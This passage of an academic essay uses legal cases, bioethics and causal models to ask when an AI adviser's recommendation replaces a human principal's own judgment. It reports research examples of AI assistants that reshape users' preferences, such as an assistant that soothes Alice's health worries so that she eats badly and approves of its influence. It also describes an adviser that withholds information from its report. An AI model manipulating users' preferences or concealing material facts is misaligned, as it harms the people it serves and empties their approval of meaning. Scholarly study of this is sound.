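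This standard depends on luck if we judge each decision by its result. Of every hundred reports Mara gets, 44 are unfavourable, and 12 of those concern sound mergers. If she weighs each report correctly and rejects all 44 mergers, the patched test finds 32 improvements and 12 replacements, although she did the same thing every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes this objection to "outcome-graded" reliance. It proposes "strategy-graded" reliance instead, which means deferring to the AI when its expected performance is better than the person's own.

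That removes the luck, but it clears the hurried Mara. By herself she would accept every merger and be right 60% of the time. The adviser is right 80% of the time, so she does better by obeying the top word. This is good for the pensioners, but the adviser's judgment settles every merger.

An experiment with used cars shows how choices can improve without anyone judging better. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. The researchers made the system right in 75% of cases whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. People who could see the two conclusions agree still followed the advice more, but they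 became no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Their score for appropriate reliance rose, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. When an adviser is right three times in four, people who follow it more often will usually make better choices, even without thinking harder about them.

### Asking for approval afterwards

Asking Mara later whether she approves is the patch that comes closest to the idea of a principal's own choice. Suppose the hurried Mara rejects the merger on Thursday, reads all forty pages on Saturday and agrees with them. If she could still withdraw the refusal on Saturday, letting it stand would be a new choice of her own. But the obedient system sent the refusal on Thursday and closed the negotiations. Her approval reflects well on the adviser, because it suggests that she would have chosen the same with more time, but it can't change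 who chose on Thursday.

A more serious problem is that the adviser may shape the principal's later approval as well as the choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its designers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and sincerely endorses how the assistant has influenced her, though she would have been horrified when she first asked for help. If later approval were enough to pass the test, the assistant would pass because it had changed what she approves of.

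Asking for approval beforehand has the opposite fault. On Thursday morning, Mara leaned towards accepting and knew nothing about the life tables, so she might well have disapproved of being talked out of the merger. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the start. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he was bound to question them later. The same paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each one either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings, which for an adviser means giving no advice.

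Asking for approval both before and after is also not enough. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, and afterwards he wants it always to show them. They note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. If strenuous exercise replaces the conspiracy theories, for example, Bob dreads it beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. His approvals and disapprovals are the same in both stories, so a trustee who knew only those could not tell in which story he had been well advised.

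## When the principal would have chosen the same anyway

Suppose the merger papers arrive when Mara has the afternoon free. The adviser recommends rejecting. Without opening the file, she tells the obedient system to reject and goes home early. If the adviser had been unavailable, she would have spent the afternoon on the papers, noticed the old life tables and rejected the merger herself. Her choice doesn't depend on the advice, so under the without-advice test the adviser did not decide, even though Mara never read the file.

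This is replacement, just as in the hurried version. The two versions differ only in what she would have done without an adviser. Her rule is to follow a recommendation if she has one and to work the matter out if she hasn't:

D(a) = a for any recommendation a, and D(∅) = J(∅)

The file contains enough to make Mara reject, so J(∅) = D(reject) = reject, and the test shows no difference. But J(∅) is an assessment she never made.

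Changing the baseline doesn't help much. If Mara had received the same facts without a recommendation, she would have read them and rejected. Another competent adviser would also have recommended rejecting, and if she had never used an adviser, she would have sent the papers to her actuary. Only the opposite recommendation would have changed her decision, since she would have signed "accept" just as readily. But she would also have switched if she had properly weighed a report that is right 80% of the time, so this baseline doesn't distinguish proper weighing from signing unread.

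The test finds nothing wrong because the fund got the decision Mara would have given it. That is enough if the trustees only want to know whether the advice cost the fund anything. If they want to know who decides about mergers, they need to know that nobody at the fund opened the file. Mara would have signed a bad recommendation in the same way, and she had no way of knowing that this one was good.

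### How many replacements the test misses

Suppose Mara obeys the adviser on every merger without reading anything. The adviser's judgment then decides every case, but the test detects only those in which she would have chosen differently. In the earlier numerical example, she leans towards accepting every merger and 56 reports in a hundred are favourable, so the test misses 56 of every hundred cases in which the adviser's judgment replaces hers.

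The share grows as both of them get better at the job. Let p be the chance that Mara would be right by herself and q the chance that the adviser is right. On a yes-or-no question, if their errors are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong.

| Mara alone is right | The adviser is right | Replacements the test misses |
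|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

In practice the figures would probably be higher, since Mara and the adviser work from the same papers and may well make the same mistakes. So the test is least sensitive when the principal is most capable and her judgment most valuable. An excellent head of a fund with an excellent adviser could stop deciding, and the test would show it only on the few files where the two would have disagreed.

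Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one cause produces an effect and so forestalls another that would have produced the same effect. Here the recommendation took the place of Mara's own study of the file. Courts have dealt with the same structure, because people who mislead others into signing something often argue that the others would have signed anyway.

### Mrs Williams signs

The Court of Appeal's *UCB Corporate Services Ltd. v Williams* (2002) concerns a family garage business in South Wales. In 1991 Toyota threatened to withdraw its franchise unless the family extended the showrooms, at a cost of about £500,000. The family's bank, NatWest, doubted that the project made commercial sense and refused to lend. Another lender, UCB, offered £700,000 on condition that the partners pay off NatWest and put up their homes as security. Christine Williams, who had never taken part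 in the business, owned her house jointly with her husband Peter, one of the partners. On 31 July she went to a meeting at the garage and signed a charge, which gave UCB a claim on the house if the partners failed to repay. A solicitor warned those present that they could lose their homes, but he didn't tell her how much the partners were borrowing or that she should get her own advice.

The business failed, and UCB sued for the house. At trial, Judge Hickinbottom found that Peter Williams had influenced his wife by keeping from her what she needed to know to make an informed decision. He had let her believe that the family was simply changing banks and that she ran no greater risk than before. The judge concluded that her "independence of decision was substantially undermined". In his view, she signed without knowing the full facts, rather than being persuaded by them that signing was right.

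The judge then asked what Christine Williams would have done if she had known everything, including NatWest's low opinion of the project, and had been free to follow her own will. He found that she would still have signed. The marriage was unhappy, but she trusted her husband completely with money, and the judge thought she would have kept that trust after learning the facts. Her father-in-law, Jack Williams, was determined to pursue the project and had already persuaded his partners. She also expected her husband to support her and the children from the business. The judge gave much weight to the example of her sister-in-law, Meinir Williams, who believed that she was risking her own home for a new debt of £700,000. Meinir had heated arguments with her husband about it but signed out of loyalty, against her better judgment. Because he found that Christine would have signed too, the judge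 ordered her to give up the house.

The judge imagined a husband who told his wife everything, not one who never raised the matter. Her barrister, Geraint Jones, objected that a wife who learned the facts would also have learned that her husband had misled her, so the judge could hardly assume that she would still trust him. Jones added that her father-in-law might have put improper pressure on her in the imagined case too. These are fair objections to the counterfactual, but the Court of Appeal saw no basis for reversing the judge's finding. It therefore had to decide the case accepting both that the influence had procured her signature and that she would have signed without it.

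### Why the second finding did not matter

Lord Justice Jonathan Parker held that the first finding was enough, and the other two judges agreed. Courts treat undue influence as a way of obtaining consent that cannot fairly count as an expression of free will. The husband's fraud had deprived his wife of the opportunity to make a free and informed choice, and that loss gave her the right to set the charge aside against him. Parker could see no reason in principle why a husband should escape the consequences by proving that his wife would have done the same thing if she had been given that opportunity.

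Judge Hickinbottom had relied on a passage from *Bank of Credit and Commerce International SA v Aboody*, an earlier decision of Parker's own court, which said that judges should not ordinarily set aside a transaction if the person complaining would probably have entered into it anyway. Parker refused to follow it because the House of Lords, then the highest court, had since held in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* that a victim of actual undue influence may have the transaction set aside "as of right". UCB's barrister, James Barker, argued that *Pitt* had overruled *Aboody* only on whether the victim must also show that the deal was clearly bad for her. Parker replied that "as of right" could only mean regardless of other considerations, including what she would otherwise have done.

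He found a further argument in *Downs v Chappell*. A couple had bought a bookshop after its owner gave them false figures about its profits. The trial judge found that the figures had induced them to buy, but he dismissed their claim because they had not proved that they would have refused to buy on the true figures. The Court of Appeal reversed him. Lord Justice Hobhouse pointed out that nobody had ever told the couple the truth, so how they would have responded to it had no bearing on whether the lies had induced them to buy.

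Parker took from this that a court must separately establish whether the misrepresentation induced the claimant to act and what she lost as a result. What she would have done otherwise is relevant only to the loss. If Christine Williams had asked for damages, the finding that she would have signed anyway would have counted against her, since someone who would have ended up in the same position has lost little or nothing through the deception. But she was asking to be freed from a charge to which she had never properly consented.

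Barker found a weakness in the comparison. In assessing damages, Hobhouse started from the premise that the couple would not have bought the shop without the fraud. Their purchase therefore depended on the fraud if the alternative was no fraud, though perhaps not if the alternative was the true figures. This makes *Downs* a less pure example of influence without dependence than it first appears. *Williams* is a better one, because the judge found that the wife would have signed even if she had known the facts and been free of her husband's influence.

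The without-advice test addresses only Parker's second question. If Mara would have rejected the merger anyway, the adviser's recommendation made no difference to the fund. Whether the recommendation settled her choice depends on what happened that afternoon, when she left the file closed. Judge Hickinbottom also answered the first question this way, by looking at what Christine Williams knew when she signed and why she did so.

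The judges also held that Christine Williams could assert her right against UCB. UCB had not misled her, but it should have checked that someone had explained the charge to her, and it had made no inquiry. She could still lose her home, though, because part of UCB's loan had paid off NatWest, which held earlier charges on the house. The court sent the question of whether UCB could rely on those charges back to the trial judge.

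### The deeper the influence

Mindy Chen-Wishart, a scholar of contract law, objects to a rule based on what the person would have done anyway because it protects people less the more deeply they are influenced. For example, Judge Hickinbottom's first reason for thinking that Christine Williams would still have signed was that she trusted her husband completely over money, and the same trust had allowed him to keep the truth from her. A more sceptical wife would have been harder to mislead and could more easily have shown that she would have refused had she known the truth. The rule in *Aboody* therefore protects a husband most when his wife has long since stopped forming her own view of his plans.

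The same holds for an adviser. If Mara consults it only now and then, she still has her own views to rely on without it, so comparing her choices with and without its advice can reveal its influence. But if she has adopted its standards, as in the case where she rejected the merger before the report arrived, she would choose the same without the advice, and the test would find no influence.

A defender of the counterfactual could answer that the judge should have removed the trust as well as the concealment, and that he might then have found that she would have refused. This would save the rule in some cases, but a court would have to imagine a different marriage, much as a trustee who compares Mara with a version of her who never used an adviser has to imagine a different career. Those who agree with Parker that the question is irrelevant don't have to imagine a different marriage or career.

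### Where the comparison stops

*Williams* is a ruling about wrongful influence. In *Etridge*, which the House of Lords decided while the *Williams* appeal was pending, Lord Nicholls explained that influence is undue when someone misuses it. A husband who slightly exaggerates his business's prospects does not misuse his influence. He does misuse it if he describes the transaction inaccurately, or if his wife relies on him for financial decisions and he puts his own interests before hers.

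Nothing like this happened to Mara. The adviser gave her an honest recommendation, the reasons were in the file, and she had the whole afternoon to read them. Parker based Christine Williams's right on her husband's having deprived her of the opportunity to choose, but Mara had the opportunity and did not take it. She could not ask a court to undo the refusal just because she had signed it unread. It would also be wrong to call the adviser manipulative on this evidence.

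Parker's reasoning also rests partly on the principle that a wrongdoer should not profit from an argument about what his victim would have done. That principle doesn't apply to an honest adviser, so the case doesn't show that anyone wronged Mara or that her decision should not stand. It does show that experienced judges could, without contradicting themselves, accept that a person would have chosen the same and still hold that the choice was not properly hers, and a trustee can do the same.

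The comparison is closer if the adviser withholds something. Judge Hickinbottom found it enough that Peter Williams had failed to disclose the greater risk to his wife, without finding that he had explicitly told her anything false. The adviser that left the savings on fees out of its report also kept from Mara information she needed to make an informed decision. If the supplier designed it to do this, proof that Mara would have rejected the merger on the full facts would be a poor defence.

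### Choosing as the person would have chosen

Doctors and families often have to decide for patients who no longer can. The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which the person deciding, called a surrogate, should choose what the patient would choose if she were able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on decisions for children, separates the standard's counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances from its moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Substituted judgment thus turns something very like the without-advice test into a rule for making decisions.

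Surrogates misjudged their relatives' preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases, according to a systematic review cited by Funer and Hempeler (2026) in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether a "patient preference predictor" could do better. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want, and an algorithm would use the patient's age, sex and other characteristics to estimate which treatment she would most likely prefer. Rid and Wendler considered using the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate may override by objecting, or as a stronger default that gives way only to compelling reasons.

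In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records and past choices. They describe S, a married woman of 26 who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on surveys might predict that most women like her would not, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would.

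The technology is at an early stage. In the later paper *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that other researchers have used a somewhat different method to build a prototype that is up to 70.6% accurate. That is about as good as surrogates or slightly better.

Suppose Mara is under anaesthetic on the day the merger needs an answer. A perfect predictor determines what she would have chosen, and the obedient system carries it out. D is by definition the choice she would have made by herself, so the test finds no replacement on this merger or on any other decision made while she is unconscious. (For someone who can't decide at all, the baseline has to be what she would choose if awake.) The predictor would still pass if she woke up and never decided anything again. For a predictor, the without-advice test therefore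 measures only accuracy. If the predictor were right 70.6% of the time, the test would find replacement in about 29 cases in a hundred, all of them wrong predictions, although the patient made no decision in any of the hundred.

### Whose choice a prediction is

Defenders of predictors could accept this verdict and reply that a perfect prediction fully respects the patient's choice. Earp and colleagues describe a similar view, on which a surrogate respects the patient's autonomy by getting the right answer, and contrast it with the view that the means matter too. Some critics who hold the second view argue that a machine cannot appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a surrogate who correctly reports what a patient wants because the two recently discussed it, but doesn't know why she wants it. Few people would say this surrogate fails to respect her,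 so it would be a double standard to demand more of a machine.

That is a good reply to the demand for reasons. But in the example, the patient had considered the question, reached a view and told someone, and the surrogate is passing that view on. A predictor may answer a question the patient never considered, and then it has no view of hers to pass on.

Funer and Hempeler build their objection on this difference. They cite Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for whom an advance directive, a document in which people settle their future treatment, is "performative, not merely evidentiary". By writing one, the patient makes a choice as well as providing evidence of what she would choose. Likewise, a perfectly reliable forecast that Mara will sign a contract tomorrow is not a signature. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank even a highly accurate prediction below a decision the patient made in advance.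 Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, also denies that delivering the right treatment amounts to respecting autonomy. He would justify predictors on other grounds, such as relieving surrogates of some of their burden.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues have since agreed that respect for autonomy is more than satisfying preferences and that it comes in degrees. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. In *Artificial intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, who surveyed German physicians, distinguish autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty requires the patient to take in the information, weigh it and decide, so no prediction can help with it. Authenticity requires only that the decision fit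 her preferences, so a good prediction can help a great deal. Benzinger and colleagues add that human surrogates cannot preserve sovereignty any more than machines can.

The defenders have a point about authenticity, but it does not apply to the unread file. The predictor's recommendation for S depends on what S values, so a good predictor would have recommended something else if she had valued other things. The merger adviser's recommendation follows from the larger fund's accounts and would have been the same for any head of any fund. When Mara signs it unread, neither her judgment nor her values play any part, even though the result happens to suit both.

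But appealing to authenticity also leads defenders away from the counterfactual they started with. The bioethicist Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice the patient would make or at the one most consistent with her values. Earp and colleagues choose her values. If a patient would have refused a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not let the predicted refusal rule out the drip. Under the without-advice test, a predictor that recommends the drip has replaced her judgment, since she would have refused. A predictor that worked as Earp and colleagues intend would therefore sometimes fail the test, while one that also copied her fears would never fail.

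Sovereignty suits the question of who decides about the merger because Mara is awake. Substituted judgment is a fallback for people who can no longer choose. When S cannot decide, a prediction doesn't take away any choice she could have made, and the alternative is a guess by relatives who disagree. Mara can open the file, and a prediction that she would have rejected the merger doesn't give her a reason to leave it closed and call the decision hers.

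Mara could authorise a predictor in advance to act for her while she is under anaesthetic. Earp and colleagues want patients to have this option, and they regard using it as self-determination. It also answers the philosopher Jakob Mainz's objection that people care about how others work out their preferences as well as about the result, since anyone who dislikes the method can decline it. Mara would then have decided who handles the merger, but she would not have decided the merger itself.

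A proposal by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, which Earp and colleagues welcome, would bring the predicted choice still closer to being the patient's own. The predictor would fill in an advance directive while the patient is well, and she would correct and approve it. If she reads the draft and weighs it, the directive is her decision, whoever drafted it. If she signs it without reading it, she is in the same position as Mara with her closed file, and nobody would notice if the predictor were perfect.

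## Finding the cause that was at work: preemption and actual causation

The Court of Appeal decided for Christine Williams by asking what had led her to sign, regardless of what she would otherwise have done. To judge Mara's unread file in the same way, a trustee needs a rule for identifying what led to a decision when something else would otherwise have produced the same one. Philosophers have sought such a rule since the 1970s. They are looking for actual causes, which are events that in fact helped bring about an effect, even if a backup would otherwise have done so.

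The simple counterfactual account, which has the same structure as the without-advice test, holds that causation is nothing more than counterfactual dependence. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther consider this account refuted by cases like that of Suzy, who breaks a window with a rock when Billy's throw would have broken it anyway. The breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, yet her throw caused it. A few philosophers defend the simple account, but most have tried to repair it.

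### Chains of dependence

Lewis saw this difficulty in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. One fires and kills the dictator, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. If she had not taken aim, he would have shot instead, so the death does not depend on her taking aim.

Lewis's solution was to look at the steps between her taking aim and the death. Once her bullet is in the air, her partner has already held his fire, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. (The ban on backtracking stops us from reasoning that without the bullet she can't have fired, in which case her partner would have.) The death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. Lewis defined a causal chain as a sequence of actual events, each depending on the one before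 it, and a cause as any event from which such a chain leads to the effect. Her taking aim is therefore a cause of the death, and no chain leads to the death from her partner.

This works for some versions of the unread file. Suppose the recommendation arrives at two o'clock, Mara writes "reject" on her pad, and a clerk takes the unopened file back to the archive at half past two. At three she reads her note and tells the obedient system to reject. If the note had been missing at three, she would have had no file to study and would have followed her first leaning, to accept. The rejection depends on the note and the note depends on the recommendation, so the recommendation is a cause.

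Now suppose the file stays on her desk. If the note had been missing at three, she would have opened the file, found the old life tables and rejected the merger by evening. The rejection doesn't depend on any event between the recommendation and her instruction, so no chain of dependence links it to the advice, and on Lewis's theory the advice didn't cause it. But whether a clerk came by can hardly affect who decided about the merger.

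Philosophers call this harder kind of case late preemption, because the main process stops its backup only by producing the effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle.

The note would count as a cause if a rejection in the evening were a different event from a rejection at three, because the rejection at three did depend on the note. Lewis thought distinguishing events by time this way made far too many things into causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of his death. Likewise, a long lunch that moved Mara's instruction from two o'clock to three would become a cause of her rejecting the merger.

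Lewis's theory also counts some events as causes that don't seem to be, since it treats a cause of a cause as always a cause. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder made him duck and ducking let him walk on, so the theory implies that the boulder caused him to walk on. Similarly, an adviser could wrongly warn Mara that pages are missing from the file. She rings the larger fund, learns that the file is complete, and studies it as she would have done anyway. The theory implies that the false warning caused her decision, because it led to the telephone call, which led to the decision. Lewis accepted results like this. He suggested that we resist them because boulders generally stop hikers, and we confuse that with what this boulder did.

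### Influence and trumping

In both kinds of preemption, the main process cuts off the backup at some point. Jonathan Schaffer invented cases, which he called trumping, where no process is cut off. Collins retells one in which, by the laws of magic, the first spell cast on any day determines what happens at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn the Prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six. The Prince becomes a frog because of Merlin's spell, though Morgana's would have had the same effect. Schaffer stipulates that the magic works at a distance, so there are no intermediate events from which to build a chain. In Lewis's more ordinary example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the superior officer, so they advance because the major ordered it.

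Partly to deal with such cases, Lewis proposed a new theory in 2000. Under the old theory, causation depended on whether one event would have happened without another. Under the new one, it also depends on how changes in the time and manner of one would have changed the time and manner of the other. Event c influences event e if a substantial range of slightly different versions of c would have led to versions of e, at least some of which differ from one another. An event is a cause if a chain of influence leads from it to the effect. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, but if the sergeant had, they would have done the same thing.

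This theory handles the unread file well, wherever the file is. If the adviser had recommended accepting, Mara would have accepted. If the recommendation had come an hour later, her instruction would have come an hour later too. But even if studying the file would have led her to favour the merger, nothing that afternoon would have changed, because she never studied it.

The theory doesn't distinguish replacement from improvement, though. When Mara read the warning about the life tables and had her actuary check it, a different report would also have led her to a different decision, as it should have. Influence also includes anything that changes when an event happens. Jonathan Bennett's example is rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Lewis allowed only alterations that are "not too distant",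 since Billy would have influenced the bottle if he had thrown early enough. Changing "reject" to "accept" alters one word in a forty-page report but reverses its advice, so it is hard to say whether that alteration is too distant.

### Holding other facts as they were

Most work on actual causes now uses causal models. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a series of definitions by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl as still the most influential. The simplest version is in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). To find out whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we suppose that she didn't throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. By the same test, Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy threw and her rock hit, and whichever of these facts we keep, the bottle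 breaks without his throw.

Let X stand for one event or several taken together. X is an actual cause of an effect in a given situation if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the effect both happened.
2. There is a set H of other variables, possibly empty, such that the effect would not have happened if X had been different while everything in H kept the value it actually had.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

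If H is empty, the second condition is the ordinary "but for" test. Anything that passes that test is therefore also a cause on this definition, which adds some causes that the test misses. The third condition excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When X consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause, and he says that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense.

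Earlier versions of the definition let a modeller give the variables in H values they never had, for instance by supposing that Billy stayed at home. Halpern dropped this because people who argue that Suzy was the cause point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit and Billy's didn't.

### The unread file in equations

To apply the definition, we need to separate what Mara would have concluded from what she did conclude. Let J = 1 mean that her own judgment, applied to the file, would come out against the merger. (So far J has stood for an assessment she reached. Here it has to cover one that she would have reached if she had opened the file.) Let A = 1 if the adviser recommends rejecting and 0 if there is no advice. W = 1 if she works through the file, R = 1 if she reaches her own conclusion to reject, and D = 1 if she rejects. The equations are

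W = 1 − A

R = W and J

D = A or R

In words, she studies the file only if she has no advice. She concludes against the merger if she studies the file and her judgment goes that way. She rejects the merger if the adviser tells her to or if she concludes against it herself. In fact A = 1 and J = 1, so W = 0, R = 0 and D = 1.

If we remove the advice, so that A = 0, then W = 1, R = 1 and D is still 1, which is why the without-advice test showed no difference. If we remove the advice but hold R at its actual value, 0, then D = 0. The second condition holds with H consisting of R alone, so the recommendation is an actual cause of the rejection.

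Changing J to 0 instead leaves D at 1, because A = 1 and R was already 0 (since W = 0). Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't make D depend on J, since A's actual value is 1, which is enough by itself for D = 1. So Mara's judgment is neither a cause nor part of one. Changing A and J together would change D, but the third condition rules out the pair because A alone already qualifies as a cause.

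Holding R at 0 means imagining that nobody advises Mara and that she works through the file without reaching a conclusion against the merger. Nobody thinks this would have happened. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixing variables in this way can seem ad hoc at first, but justifies it as a way to isolate the effect along one path by keeping everything off that path as it was. Here, holding R at 0 separates what the recommendation did from what Mara would have done without it.

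### A criterion that looks at the principal's assessment

Counting the adviser as the one who decided whenever its advice was an actual cause of the decision would be worse than using the "but for" test. Every "but for" cause is an actual cause, so the new test would give the wrong result in every case of good advice where the old one did, and in some others.

The equations suggest asking about Mara's assessment instead. The repaired criterion is then:

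*Advice replaces the principal's judgment if and only if the principal's own assessment is not among the actual causes of the decision.*

It finds replacement in the unread file, because J is not a cause of D. It also clears the good advice. When the adviser told the unhurried Mara about the life tables, her assessment came out against the merger because of what she had learned, and she acted on it:

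J = A

D = J

Here she reads the report, so what she would conclude is what she does conclude. If J had been 0, D would have been 0, so her assessment is a cause. The advice is also a cause, but that doesn't count against her assessment being one.

For the hurried Mara, J = 0 and D = A. Her leaning had no effect, so the criterion classifies the case as replacement, as the old test did. If the adviser only predicts what Mara is about to do and recommends it, there is no replacement under the criterion, because the decision follows J and the recommendation has no effect.

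The merger figures show how much this improves on the old test. With the good adviser, the old test counted 44 cases out of 100 as replacement whether or not Mara weighed the reports. The repaired criterion counts none if she weighs them and all 100 if she obeys them. It also removes much of the trouble over baselines, because it varies Mara's assessment instead of the advice, and an assessment of a yes-or-no question has only one alternative.

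### Both reasons at once

The unread file is easy in one respect, because Mara's judgment played no part in the decision. It is harder to say who decided when she forms a view and also defers. Suppose she rejects a merger if either she or her adviser finds against it. She studies the file, concludes that she should reject the merger, and sees that the adviser recommends the same. Then D = A or J, with A = 1 and J = 1. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are both at work and each is enough by itself.

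Neither the advice nor Mara's assessment passes the "but for" test, and holding other variables fixed doesn't help, because there are no others. On Halpern's definition, the advice and the assessment together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Whether the criterion is met therefore depends on whether "among the actual causes" includes parts of causes. If it doesn't, the criterion implies that the decision wasn't Mara's, although she had studied the case, reached a view and would have acted on it against the adviser's recommendation. That seems wrong, so it is better to count parts.

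Some definitions avoid the question. One tradition, which began with a legal test, treats a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists recent work by Sander Beckers that builds on it. Mara's finding and her cautious rule are together sufficient for rejection, so her finding counts as a full cause. In the case of the unread file, the finding does not count as one, because it could lead to a rejection only if she read the file.

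Counting parts of causes can give credit to a precaution that was never needed. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to use the poison. The antidote isn't a cause of the victim's survival, which most people find correct, but it is part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Similarly, a principal who is ready to overrule bad advice but never needs to could get credit for decisions.

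Most people defer partly to an adviser, and Halpern's example of two polluters can be adapted to these cases. Suppose Mara gives 100 points to the adviser's recommendation to reject and 60 to her own adverse finding, and rejects if the total reaches some threshold. She has both, so the total is 160.

| Points needed to reject | Without the advice | Without her own finding | Is her assessment a cause? |
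|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 points, accepts | 100 points, accepts | Yes |
| 80 | 60 points, accepts | 100 points, rejects | No |
| 50 | 60 points, rejects | 100 points, rejects | Only as part of a pair |

At a threshold of 120, the adviser replaced Mara according to the without-advice test, but she still had a say according to the repaired criterion. At 80, the adviser replaced her according to both, even though she studied the file and gave her own view substantial weight. Some will think this harsh. Halpern is unsure about the corresponding case in his river example, where one company's 100 kilograms of pollutant is enough to kill the fish and the other company's 60 is not. He notes that the law would typically count the smaller polluter as a contributing cause.

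### When the adviser's word outranks hers

Trumping looks almost the same from outside. Mara studies the file, finds against the merger, and sees that the adviser also recommends rejecting it. But this time her rule is to follow the adviser if they disagree. Her finding is then like the sergeant's shout, because it agrees with an order that would have prevailed over it had they conflicted.

If A can only be "reject" or "no advice", this rule has the same equation as the cautious one, D = A or J. Both versions of Mara reject if the adviser tells her to and follow their own view if it gives no advice. They differ only when the adviser recommends accepting a merger that she has found against, which the cautious Mara rejects and the deferential Mara accepts.

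The model has to include that possibility, so A now takes three values, "reject", "accept" and "no advice". For the deferential Mara, changing A from "reject" to "accept" now changes the decision, so the recommendation is a cause by itself. Her finding is no longer part of a cause, because the third condition removes superfluous members from the pair. The criterion therefore classifies her case as replacement, which is the right result if the major is the one who moved the soldiers. For the cautious Mara, a recommendation to accept would have made no difference, so her finding remains part of a cause.

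The question of baselines therefore remains in part. Whenever the adviser and the principal agree, the verdict may depend on which other recommendations the modeller lets the adviser make.

### Two routes to the same decision

Suppose the adviser makes no recommendation and only tells Mara to begin with the pages on pension debts. She finds the old life tables there and rejects the merger. Without that suggestion, she would have begun with the contract, found a clause that lets the larger fund cut members' benefits, and rejected the merger for that reason.

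In Hall's example of the same structure, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives exactly as it would have done anyway. Most philosophers say that the flip did not cause the arrival. Halpern shows that whether the flip is a cause under his own definition depends on how one describes the railway. If a single variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause. If "the train went left" and "the train went right" are separate variables, the flip is a cause, because we can hold the first at "no", undo the flip, and get a train that never arrives. Halpern would set that verdict aside because a train that fails to go left when the switch points left is less normal than what happened. He had proposed such appeals to normality earlier, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern,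 2008) concluded that there must be more to causation than structural equations.

The dispute matters less in Mara's case. Whether or not the adviser's suggestion caused her to reject the merger, she rejected it because she concluded that she should, and she would have done the same on the other route. Her assessment is a cause whichever side is right, so her case does not count as replacement under the criterion.

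### What the model has to contain

The case of the unread file is troublingly similar to the railway case. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) compares the equations for early preemption with those for a simple switch, and they differ by a single variable, which represents the backup's readiness to act. In Mara's case that variable is J. If we leave it out and assume that she would find the flaw, the equations become R = 1 − A and D = A or R, which is a switch. A defender of the adviser could then argue that the recommendation only gave Mara a shorter route to the same decision.

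If the model instead leaves out W and R, it reduces to D = A or J, the equation for overdetermination, and Mara gets part of the credit for a file she never opened. Similarly, if a model of the bottle contains only the two throws and the breaking, nothing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, so Halpern has to add variables for whose rock hit. The criterion therefore gives a sensible verdict on the unread file only if the model records both what Mara would have concluded and whether she concluded it.

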